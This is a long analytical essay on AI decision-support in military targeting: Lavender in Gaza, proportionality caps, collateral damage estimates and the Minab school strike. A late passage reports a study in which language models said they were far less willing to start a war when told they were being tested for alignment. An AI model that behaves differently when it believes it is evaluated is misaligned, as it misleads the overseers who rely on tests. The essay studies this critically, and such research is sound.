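In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument that machines could tell fighters from civilians better than people can. He was writing about armed robots, but his reasons apply at least as well to software that advises people. Machines can combine more information than a person can, they feel neither fear nor anger, and they don't distort what they observe to fit what they expect. As an example of people making that last mistake, he cited the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian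 airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported it descending towards them.

In a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, Schmitt argued that a system's lawfulness depends on where a commander uses it, so a crude sensor may be acceptable in a desert with no civilians but not in a town. The tunnel-entrance case above supports this claim. He added that if a new system would spare more civilians, an attacker may have a duty to use it where feasible. This is also right, and people who want to keep AI out of targeting altogether have not found a good answer to it.

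More data helps only if it bears on whether a person is a fighter. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, later identified as the head of Unit 8200, gave examples of features that could raise a person's score, including changing phones every few months and changing address often. These may be faintly suspicious in peacetime, but in October 2023 the Israeli army ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to move south, and within weeks 1.7 million had left their homes. Families shared, lost and swapped phones. If Lavender relied on such features, the war was making innocent people resemble suspects, and a sample that officers checked two weeks into the war would have missed much of this effect.

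Richer data could also help protect civilians. An analyst who suspects someone of being a fighter could use the software to look for any evidence that the person is a civilian, such as a hospital payroll record or a daily commute to a school. None of the officers described anyone using Lavender this way.

AI's lack of anger is an advantage. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical staff, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. B. defended Lavender on these grounds, saying, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier.

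But the anger had already entered through human decisions. People chose to target every junior member at home, decided who counted as an operative in the training data, lowered the threshold and raised the allowance. Another officer thought the policy on civilian deaths "had an element of revenge". The machine carried out these choices thousands of times without the reluctance that might have slowed an angry person down. Unlike a mood, a threshold is a number, so an investigator with access to the logs could find out who changed it and when.

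Supporters also argue from necessity. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026) calls Lavender an inevitable part of the conflict, and one of the anonymous officers argued that war leaves no time to investigate every junior militant. That is true once an army has decided to kill every junior militant in his home, but it doesn't justify the decision.

Whether software recognises targets more reliably than people do depends on what it has to recognise. Software is very good with faces. In a 2018 comparison by P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, professional face examiners had a median score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the best algorithm scored 0.96. One examiner working with that algorithm did better than two examiners working together. The public figures for military objects are older and worse. In the Pentagon's numbers for Maven, the software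 was well behind human analysts, though today's models may well have closed that gap. According to Ynetnews, Israeli officials have confirmed using facial recognition in Gaza, and a face match would have caught some of the cases in which a stranger was carrying a militant's phone.

Neither skill is enough to tell whether a person is a fighter or a civilian. A perfect face match establishes who someone is, but not whether they fight. The only public figures on that question are Lavender's 10 and 15 percent, and nobody has published a comparable figure for human analysts working without the software. The 90 percent was a rate of agreement with human checkers, so it could not have shown that Lavender was more accurate than they were. Steadiness also has a drawback, because a bad label in the training data puts everyone with the same profile at risk at once, whereas different analysts make different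 mistakes, and colleagues sometimes catch them.

Arkin supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous systems until they could meet such a standard. A test for decision-support software would not be difficult to design. Two teams of analysts who cannot see the software's scores would each judge the same random sample of flagged people against the legal definition of a fighter. The army would then compare how often the teams disagree with each other and how often they disagree with the software, and repeat the test whenever the threshold changes. The Israeli army ran a small version of this test once, in October 2023, according to its officers, but has never published the result. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the Israeli tools served speed more than accuracy, but acknowledges that no outsider can be sure without access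 to the systems.

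## Proportionality: weighing civilian harm against military advantage

The rule of proportionality allows an attack on a lawful target that will probably kill civilians, as long as the expected harm stays within a limit that depends on the attack's military advantage. Software already supplies some of the figures for this judgment. People who study targeting disagree about whether software could also make the judgment, and about how the figures affect the officers who rely on them.

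### The rule, and the stricter test for a crime

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks that may be expected to kill or injure civilians, or damage civilian objects, to a degree "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "concrete and direct" exclude speculative gains, such as the hope that bombing will turn a population against its government. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to apply this rule.

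Proportionality compares the "expected" civilian harm with the "anticipated" military advantage, so it depends on what the attacker could foresee before the attack. An attack that kills thirty people whom nobody could have known about may be lawful, while an attack on a house the attacker believed was full may be unlawful even if the house was empty. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE (2026) on Israel's twelve-day war with Iran calls the test "conduct-oriented, not result-oriented".

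Courts measure the attacker against a reasonable commander. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Commanders therefore cannot defend themselves by saying that they sincerely believed destroying a truck justified a hundred deaths, or that they never looked at the intelligence. According to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the same tribunal concluded that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system.

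Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the expected civilian harm will be "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" military advantage. Some attacks therefore break the law of war without being crimes under the statute.

Each attack needs its own proportionality assessment. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) criticises Israeli experts who weighed civilian harm against the survival of the state, a comparison that has no basis in this body of law. Under that test, almost any strike in a war for survival would count as proportionate. Britain and several other NATO members interpret "attack" slightly more broadly. When they ratified the protocol, they declared that they would count the advantage of an attack considered as a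 whole. They can therefore treat a raid by twelve aircraft as one attack, but they cannot count winning the war as the advantage of each bomb.

### Two quantities without a common unit

Suppose a strike would destroy a mortar and kill three members of a family. The two can't be subtracted directly from each other, so a planner could try to express both in lives by estimating how many people the mortar would otherwise kill. This works fairly well when the mortar is shelling a village, but most military advantage is harder to convert into lives. Destroying a bridge may delay an enemy brigade by a day, and the value of that delay depends on the commander's plan, whether there is another crossing, and what the enemy does next. Even if the planner had a good estimate of the soldiers a strike would save, the treaty doesn't specify how many civilian deaths each saved soldier could justify.

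Some comparisons don't require a common unit for civilian harm and military advantage. If two weapons would both destroy the mortar and one would kill fewer people, the attacker must choose that one. Extreme cases are also clear. Collapsing a full hospital ward to kill a sentry is excessive, while killing one civilian driver in an attack on an army headquarters is not. Cases between those extremes leave a lot of room for disagreement. The committee on NATO's bombing doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to civilian harm and military advantage.

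*Unreliable Protection* (2020) presented two wartime scenarios to legal and moral experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens, and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. It found that the experts and officers, unlike the laypeople, responded well to the facts that ought to matter, but that the experts did not agree with one another. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that the Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than the American ones did. Three years later, during the war in Gaza, other Israeli officers described allowances of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter. How much harm officers accept in a questionnaire may predict little about what they will approve under new orders.

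*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether the principle can guide anyone in practice. It proposes treating proportionality as a matter of the commander's virtue. That may describe good commanders accurately, but an investigator would find it harder to check a commander's character than a number.

### How staff estimate the harm

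The assessment of civilian harm begins with the collateral damage estimate. The US method, set out in a 2012 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has five levels of increasing detail. Staff stop as soon as they judge the risk to be low, and only the last level includes an estimate of the number of casualties.

Suppose a fighter lives in an apartment building, and military staff need to forecast how many civilians a strike on it would kill. They first map the area within which the weapon's blast and fragments would be dangerous, adding a margin for delivery error. They then look at the buildings inside that area, because a concrete frame may stand where brick walls would fall. Next they estimate how many people are inside, using reference tables of population density by building type and time of day. If the danger area covers 600 square metres of floor and the table gives two people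 per 100 square metres at night, the estimate is 12 people. If the weapon typically kills a third of the people in such a building, the forecast is 4 deaths. At midday, when the table gives one person per 100 square metres, the forecast is 2. For a school, the forecast would be higher at midday than at night.

AI can help with each of these steps, though not equally. Estimates of weapon effects rely mostly on physics and test data, so software mainly helps by comparing more combinations of bomb, fuse and angle than a person has time for. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Guardian report that Maven recommends weapons according to stocks and past performance against similar targets. Stocks are a legitimate concern for an army, but considering them may favour a plentiful bomb over a scarce one that would kill fewer people.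 For the second step, image recognition can identify a building's construction and use.

The number of people inside is usually the least reliable figure, and AI could help most with it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) describes an analysis by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who studied more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and looked for points where software might have prevented them. His proposals include software that could warn of civilians passing through, whom a density table cannot show, and detect changes to the scene since staff made the estimate.

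The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, along with an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) points out that nobody has independently verified the figure and that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate. After staff cuts, the centre has few people left to keep the layer current.

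In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly used a simple statistical model to estimate how many people were in a building. According to Just Security, the army divided the territory into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi activity in each with prewar levels. If activity suggested that half of a sector's people had left, staff assumed that half of each building's residents had left too, so they counted five people in a building that usually housed ten. The army rarely checked who was inside. Sources in the NZ Herald describe a method that also used image recognition on drone footage.

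The phone method has several sources of error. Phones go offline during power cuts, small children don't carry them, and the population figures in data that the army published, apparently by accident, matched a ten-year-old census. Even perfect phone data would leave another problem. If a sector has ten buildings with ten residents each, and half the people leave while the remaining 50 gather in five of the buildings, the model estimates five people per building. That average is right, but the estimate is wrong for every building, since each holds either ten people or none. The army also wasn't choosing buildings at random. If it attacked a house because a man had come home to it, that house was more likely than its neighbours to have a family in it.

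Statistical estimates can still be more accurate than traditional intelligence. Just Security recalls that Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used the serial numbers of captured tanks to estimate German production at 246 a month. Spies had estimated 1,400, and German records later showed 245. People could trust the mathematicians' estimate once they had compared it with the records. Checking a collateral damage estimate similarly requires counting the dead after a strike, and Just Security reports that the Israeli army rarely tried to do this, even when it reviewed its attacks.

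Estimating civilian harm involves value judgments that look technical, such as whether to report the average or the worst plausible case, whether to count a man of unknown status as a civilian, and whether to include harm that occurs after the explosion. Georgetown Law's *Introduction to IHL Series* discusses Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power system, which had destroyed about 90 percent of the country's thermal generation by May 2025. The estimated death toll of a night strike on a single power station might be zero, even if the strike leaves a city without heat in January.

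### Four expected deaths under a cap of five

Suppose software forecasts 4 civilian deaths from a strike on the apartment building, with a plausible range of 1 to 15, and the orders allow up to 5 for this class of target. The invented figures below show how such a range could arise.

| Situation in the building | People inside | Share killed | Deaths | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most residents have left | 3 | one third | 1 | 55% |
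| The usual residents are at home | 12 | one third | 4 | 30% |
| Displaced relatives have moved in and the building collapses | 25 | 60% | 15 | 15% |

The expected death toll is 0.55 × 1 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 15 = 4, which is below the cap of five, so the strike passes. But about one such strike in seven kills 15 people, three times the cap, and those strikes account for 2.25 of the 4 expected deaths. An officer who sees only the average cannot tell this building from one where four deaths are nearly certain.

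The treaty does not define "expected" as a statistical average. If a commander knows that a strike has a 15 percent chance of killing 15 people, that is part of the available information, and a reasonable commander would use it. If the target might justify 4 deaths but not 15, the commander needs to find out whether the building is crowded. If a drone could detect this and the commander cancelled the strike in those cases, the expected deaths per planned strike would fall from 4 to 1.75, but 15 percent of planned strikes would not go ahead.

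A narrower range would not settle legality either. Suppose two men are both classed as "junior fighter". One is about to fire a mortar at a town, and the other is a guard asleep on leave whose unit no longer exists. If a strike on either man is forecast to kill 4 civilians and the cap is 5, both strikes pass. Stopping the mortar could plausibly justify the expected harm, but killing the guard gains almost nothing, so four civilian deaths would be excessive. The cap limits civilian harm without accounting for military advantage. It would also block a strike on a missile aimed at a crowded city if the forecast were 6 civilian deaths, even though that strike may well be lawful.

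Whoever chose the number 5 presumably weighed civilian harm against military advantage, but only once, for a typical member of the class. If 5 was right for the typical junior fighter, it is too high for everyone of less military importance. Nobody has then made the individual assessment that the law requires for any of them, though each file contains a figure that looks like the result of one.

A low cap on expected civilian casualties can add restraint if exceeding it requires a more senior officer's approval. The United States used to set cut-off values for this purpose, sometimes as low as zero, but had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. The values did not define what was lawful, and the Israeli army says the same of its own numbers. However, officers may come to treat the approval threshold as an allowance and stop asking whether the target justifies the expected harm when the forecast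 is below it.

A fixed number could also be used to restrict strikes. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a proposal, made with Yuval Shany, under which a strike assisted by decision-support software would be presumptively illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm. Strikes below that level would still need the ordinary weighing. This removes the fault in the example, because staying below the level would no longer count as permission. Shereshevsky concedes that the rule might reward an enemy for hiding among civilians, which is the main reason armies would refuse it.

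### Whether software should do the weighing

The argument for computing more of the proportionality judgment starts from how badly people make it unaided. If experts disagree as widely as *Unreliable Protection* found, whether a family lives or dies may depend on which officer is on duty. Software would treat like cases alike. It would also record each forecast and its range, so staff could compare many forecasts with the actual death counts and correct the model. Officers already weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and requiring an army to enter a figure for the harm it would accept would be more honest than letting it rely on the word "excessive".

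The claim about testing holds only for forecasts of civilian harm. A forecast of 4 deaths can turn out to be wrong, but no later event shows whether 4 deaths were excessive. A machine-learning system would have to learn what counts as excessive from examples that people have labelled. If the labels record which strikes commanders approved, the system learns what commanders approved, including their mistakes. If the labels are expert opinions, the developers have to decide which experts were right when they disagreed. The output would be consistent, but one bad rule would affect every case, as with a bad label in the training data for a target list. The claim about honesty depends on armies publishing these figures, which they keep secret.

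Taylor Kate Woodcock has made the best-known legal argument against delegating proportionality assessments to AI. According to a summary of her article by the Asser Institute (2023), a research centre for international law in The Hague, current systems cannot make the contextual and value-based judgments that proportionality requires. She is familiar with the opposing project, since the University of Amsterdam lists her as a co-author of a 2022 paper on modelling the analysis computationally. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, acknowledges that AI tools can improve situational awareness but raises concerns about their effect on human thinking.

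The worry about numerical estimates of civilian harm concerns officers more than machines. Once a screen shows an estimate of 4, people tend to adjust from that number, and they stop discussing harm that has no field on the screen, such as the loss of a neighbourhood's only water pump. Shoker and Dorsey argue that turning such assessments into thresholds steers commanders towards the machine's choice. A paper table would have the same effect, and armies used numbers long before they had AI, but software is faster and puts figures on quantities that used to be openly a matter of opinion.

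An attempt at a full computation shows how odd those figures can be. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human planner and an AI agent, with scores of 0.50 and 0.40, who spend an hour weighing the suppression of an air-defence network against civilian internet outages. The modelled military advantage falls sharply below zero, partly because the model ties it to how much authority the team has, although the planners' authority has no bearing on how important the network is. The simulation may be useful for studying teamwork, but its output would badly mislead a commander who saw it labelled "military advantage".

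It is better for software to forecast civilian harm and for a named person to weigh that harm against the military advantage. Software can still help with the weighing, for example by retrieving earlier decisions on similar targets, as War on the Rocks proposes. That would make commanders more consistent, and a commander who departed from precedent could explain why.

### What the experiments have found

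Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested whether people defer to software when civilian lives are at stake. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially when the collateral damage was high. This gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits. People answering one careful question may behave differently from officers who have already reviewed dozens of targets in a shift.

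*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested how advice affects the moral judgments of 62 US military cadets. The cadets trained for three months with an assistant, either a humanoid robot or a person, and then faced a dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, at almost the same rate for robot and human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen ended with their original answer. No group answered three times without advice, so repeated questioning may explain some of the changes. Still, if judgments about the value of civilian lives change this easily, the order in which a system presents considerations could matter as much as their content.

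*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Three experts in military law turned proportionality and other legal rules into checklists, which other language models used to grade the answers. The share of legally compliant decisions ranged from 31 percent, for a small model that runs on a laptop, to 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, accounting for 38 percent of the total. Small models committed most of the violations. The stronger models made subtler mistakes, sometimes misjudging proportionality when balancing several objectives.

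All three models that did the marking were also among the nine tested, so each marked its own answers. The checklists also give fixed answers to questions that other experts dispute, so the 92 percent figure measures agreement with three particular lawyers. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher.

An older experiment, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), measured how much civilian harm models tolerate. It ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and gave each possible strike a simulated number of civilian casualties. The strikes the models chose averaged 16.5 casualties in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. Llama averaged 28.4 and Gemini 17.6, so the choice of supplier affected how much harm was tolerated. The measure omits military advantage, and targets may have been worth more late in a crisis,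 so the rise alone does not establish that the strikes became disproportionate.

Laboratory scores also need careful reading because models may answer differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to order a full-scale war. The experiment collected 12,800 answers and varied five factors, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the prompts opened with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness was 20.7 without this sentence and 7.3 with it. Without the sentence, 17 models gave the most weight to the probability of success and three to the number of civilian victims. The number of models giving the most weight to civilian victims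 rose to 12 when the sentence was added.

The order changed mainly because success received less weight, while the weight on civilian victims barely changed. The test concerned starting a war, which is a different decision from approving a strike, and the options were only "low" and "high". But an army that openly tests a model for its respect for civilians could see a balance of considerations that the model would not apply in ordinary use. Evaluators would do better to make the test part of routine work so that its purpose is hidden.

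### Legal justifications drafted by software

Reports on Maven describe two different legal functions. Military Times reported that it drafts legal justifications for strikes, while The Decoder, citing the Guardian, describes automated reasoning that evaluates the legal grounds for a strike. An evaluation may show that a strike lacks legal grounds, but someone who asks for a justification has already assumed that it has them. The Pentagon has not explained which of the two its officers ask for. Olson noted in March 2026 that no one had disclosed whether Claude made casualty estimates.

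The practice is spreading beyond Maven. According to a University of Amsterdam project on military legal assistants, the US military requires its officers to use a platform called GenAI.mil, and the Dutch armed forces have their own model, DefGPT. The project expects commanders to use such chatbots to assess the legality of planned operations and to write reports afterwards that include legal conclusions. If the same system drafts both, the report may repeat the errors in the assessment.

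Junior lawyers already work from templates, and commanders have always signed memos that others drafted. If software writes the routine paragraphs about coordinates and weapons, the lawyer may have more time for the difficult one. That paragraph has to state the military advantage expected from the particular target, the expected civilian harm and its range, and why that harm is not excessive in relation to the advantage.

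A language model can write the proportionality paragraph of a targeting memo without anyone having weighed the civilian harm against the military advantage, which makes the memo weaker evidence. Under the law, an attack is judged by the commander's reasoning at the time, so the memo matters as a record of that reasoning. A generated memo shows what a reasonable commander could have thought, but an investigator needs to know what the actual commander thought.

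The errors in such drafts would also be hard to see. Li and colleagues found that models broke the law mostly because they failed to notice that a legal constraint applied, and seldom after they had identified one. A memo with that fault would read smoothly and contain no bad argument for a reviewer to catch, but it would leave out a fact such as the clinic on the ground floor. Shoker and Dorsey add that AI companies do not include the law of war among the tests that decide whether a model is safe to sell. They also note that Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers, who would have to catch such omissions.

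War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a red team, a group that attacks a plan before the enemy does. For legal memos, the system would draft the strongest case against each strike, and the commander would answer it in their own words before approving the strike. This would take longer than signing a finished justification, but the answer would be evidence of what the commander weighed.

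## Precautions: checking a target before striking it

Distinction and proportionality both depend on what an attacker knows about a target, and the duty of precautions concerns how much effort the attacker must make to find out.

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object, and to choose weapons, methods and timing that keep civilian harm low. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The article also imposes a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, from the start of planning through the strike. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, treats the duty to verify as customary law that binds the United States.

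Most of the argument is about the word "feasible". Britain and NATO take it to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, and Britain's declaration on ratifying the protocol adds that both humanitarian and military considerations count. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign called the duty high but not absolute. A platoon under fire can check much less than a planning staff with a month to prepare, and the law requires less of it. Just Security lists the operating environment and the available time and resources as the relevant factors, and concludes that target data must at least be reasonably current.

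As with proportionality, compliance depends more on the attacker's effort than on the outcome. An officer who never checks a target has breached Article 57 even if the building turns out to be a barracks.

### Whether faster software raises the standard

A commander can use the time that software saves to check the same targets more closely or to strike more targets with the same scrutiny as before. Article 57 does not mention the number of targets, so a commander who strikes more can argue that checking each one properly was not practicable.

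Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a fixed target with a recent satellite image and a public map. Checking a thousand targets would then take 500 hours. Ten analysts on twelve-hour shifts would finish in a little over four days, and one analyst would need six weeks. The half hour is invented, but each check would have to take far longer to be impracticable for the US military in February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the opening strikes on Iran followed months "and in some cases, years" of planning against that set of targets, as Human Rights Watch noted.

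Lack of time is a good excuse for checking a target less thoroughly if the enemy caused the rush. A missile launcher that has just left a tunnel may fire within minutes. There is no such deadline for a building that has stood in the same place for decades, and a government that decides both when a war begins and how many buildings to hit that day creates its own rush. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* quotes Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, as saying that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as haste in combat, especially in a war launched by choice.

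The best reply is that surprise has military value. An attacker who destroys the enemy's missiles and headquarters in one blow may lose fewer people and end the war sooner, and military considerations count in deciding which precautions are feasible. But surprise is a much stronger reason to strike immediately at things that can move, shoot or give orders than at a naval building that would still be there on the fourth day.

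Schmitt argues that a state may have to use a tool it owns if the tool would spare civilians. This follows the usual approach to precision weapons. The law doesn't oblige a state to buy guided bombs, but a state that has them must consider using them. Militaries with greater means are therefore held to a higher standard. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* applies this to Minab, arguing that if journalists and human rights groups could establish within days that the building was separate from the base, states with far better intelligence could have done so before the strike.

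Under this approach, if "feasible" refers only to the tools and people a commander has, a government can lower the standard by not buying the tool or by dismissing the people. The obvious answer is the duty of constant care, together with the 1999 committee's view that commanders have to set up an effective intelligence-gathering system, but neither specifies how many analysts are enough. A tool also has to work before anyone can have a duty to use it, and an untested one could make checking worse if staff trusted it.

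### A base that became a school

Minab lies in southern Iran, near the Strait of Hormuz. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood in the corner of a compound belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the country's most powerful military organisation. A representative of an Iranian teachers' union told Amnesty that the building had once been the compound's command headquarters. Girls and boys studied there on separate floors, although many reports call it a girls' school.

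Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the base's guarded perimeter. According to Human Rights Watch, between February and September 2016 a new inner wall cut the building off from the base, an entrance without a security post opened onto the street, and two watchtowers disappeared. By August 2017 the yard had a football pitch, and images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and play markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian report *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*.

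An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so nothing came of it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020.

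Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. Repeated approval is arguably worse than none, because an entry confirmed several times looks more reliable than one nobody has opened since 2013.

Accounts do not quite agree on what planners thought they were hitting. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on the approved list as a factory, while another spoke of an arms depot in the same area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is odd, because images that old would date from early 2019, and commercial images from 2018 already show the pitch and the painted walls. Perhaps the military's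 images were older or poorer than that, or perhaps they did show a school and nobody recognised it. Newer images would help in the first case, but not if reviewers weren't looking for signs of a school.

### The days before the strike

Most public knowledge of the final days comes from CNN's reports in July 2026 and a Bloomberg investigation in September, which also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Both rely on anonymous officials. Some of Bloomberg's sources were directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

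The administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command, which ran the campaign, gave the Guard's navy high priority. The New Indian Express reports that staff had only days to assess and approve the targets because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before the attack.

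Analysts tried to refresh the old records, starting with mobile and high-threat targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, but they did not reach many of the fixed sites, some of which had records more than ten years old. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that the information needed fresh verification. Commanders who wanted to move quickly set the alerts aside, which CNN's sources attributed to "expediency". *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), written for China's Xinhua news agency, also relays that both MIDB and MARS carried the warning, and that Pentagon leaders kept pressing officers for targets for weeks after the war began.

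It is unclear whether the school's own entry carried an alert or whether there was only a general notice covering the Iranian records. The difference matters somewhat, because a commander can dismiss a general notice about thousands of entries without thinking about any particular building, but has to make a decision about a file that carries its own warning.

Staff then entered the site into Maven with its old label. In earlier wars, it had taken hours to list proposed targets and work out how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this work in several minutes, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

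People still reviewed the target, in a sequence that traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high from stage to stage. Suppose each of these six groups has an 80 percent chance of noticing a wrong target. If they worked from separate evidence, the chance that all six would miss it would be about 1 in 15,600. If they all read the same wrong database entry, they would very probably all miss the error, so the other five reviews would add almost nothing to the first. According to Just Security, the lawyers' review of a file with a stale classification would not have exposed the error.

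Two checks could have brought in separate evidence. One is vetting the intelligence behind the target, an optional step under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. The other is the last look that reviewers take 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which Albergotti described in Semafor in March. If reviewers notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. The software best placed to find the new wall would therefore have run only if a reviewer had already noticed an anomaly.

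Nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the site either. Hegseth's Pentagon-wide cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and officials told Bloomberg that there was also a decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. The team's review was never mandatory, but it had become routine. In it, the team maps the civilian surroundings, judges whether noncombatants are present and proposes less dangerous ways to strike. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. It seems fairly likely that it would have, because the team starts from a map of the town instead of the target file.

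These early checks mattered more because US ships fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at coordinates, and a launch crew at sea cannot see the building. A pilot overhead can sometimes see children in a yard and turn away. With a Tomahawk, that last check depends on someone watching the site by satellite or drone, and there is no report that anyone was.

### The morning of 28 February

The strike took place on a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that staff learned that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. and phoned parents to ask them to come early. At 10:15 state media announced that every school in the country was closing. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged 6 and 7, who told him their father was on the way. Ten minutes later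 he heard the explosions. Other families were still travelling in from surrounding villages.

A satellite image from 10:23 shows the school intact. Iranian officials said the strike came at about 10:45. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawks hit the building and its grounds. Just Security describes three impacts, with enough time after the first for the principal to move pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile then hit. AP could not establish the number of impacts. If there was such an interval, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack raises the question of whether anyone looked at the result of the first missile before the next one struck.

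Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to 182. Amnesty cites the Iranian authorities' figure of 156. Airwars, a London group that documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and estimates the total at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths within days, and by 11 March American newspapers were citing at least 175 from the same source. The highest figure, 182, comes from later reports of 168 children and 14 teachers. It is doubtful because Airwars found the names of 26 dead school staff, and someone may have mistaken the total of 168 dead for the number of children.

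Even if the database entry had been correct, the planners would still have had duties under Article 57, which covers the timing of an attack. Amnesty measured about 74 metres between the school and the nearest building that US forces targeted in the base. Planners who knew about the school would have had good reason to hit the base at night.

Planners may have made a mistake about a second protected building as well as the school. The Guard navy's health command ran a clinic inside the compound, and Human Rights Watch found an impact on its roof. Military clinics have legal protection unless the enemy misuses them. The clinic opened in January 2025, and someone uploaded a photograph of its sign to Google Maps in February 2026.

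Iran also had a duty to keep civilians away from its own military objectives as far as feasible, and Amnesty concludes that the authorities should not have put a school next to a Guard base. Some of the pupils were the children of officers who worked at the base. The school's location counts against the Iranian government, but it does not reduce the attacker's duties to the children.

### A bad record, a trusted system or a hurried war

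American officials told The New York Times in March that the strike was probably an ordinary human error in wartime and unlikely to be the result of new technology. Albergotti's sources went further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. People had missed public information and changes in satellite pictures, both of which software is good at finding. Reuters reported that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

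The CIA's similar mistake in Belgrade in 1999, made with an out-of-date map, supports this reading. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, by a political scientist who writes as dolos, calls spectacular targeting errors "a kind of normal accident". A military attacks simplified representations of distant places, and keeping those representations accurate takes a great deal of coordination that nobody notices until it fails.

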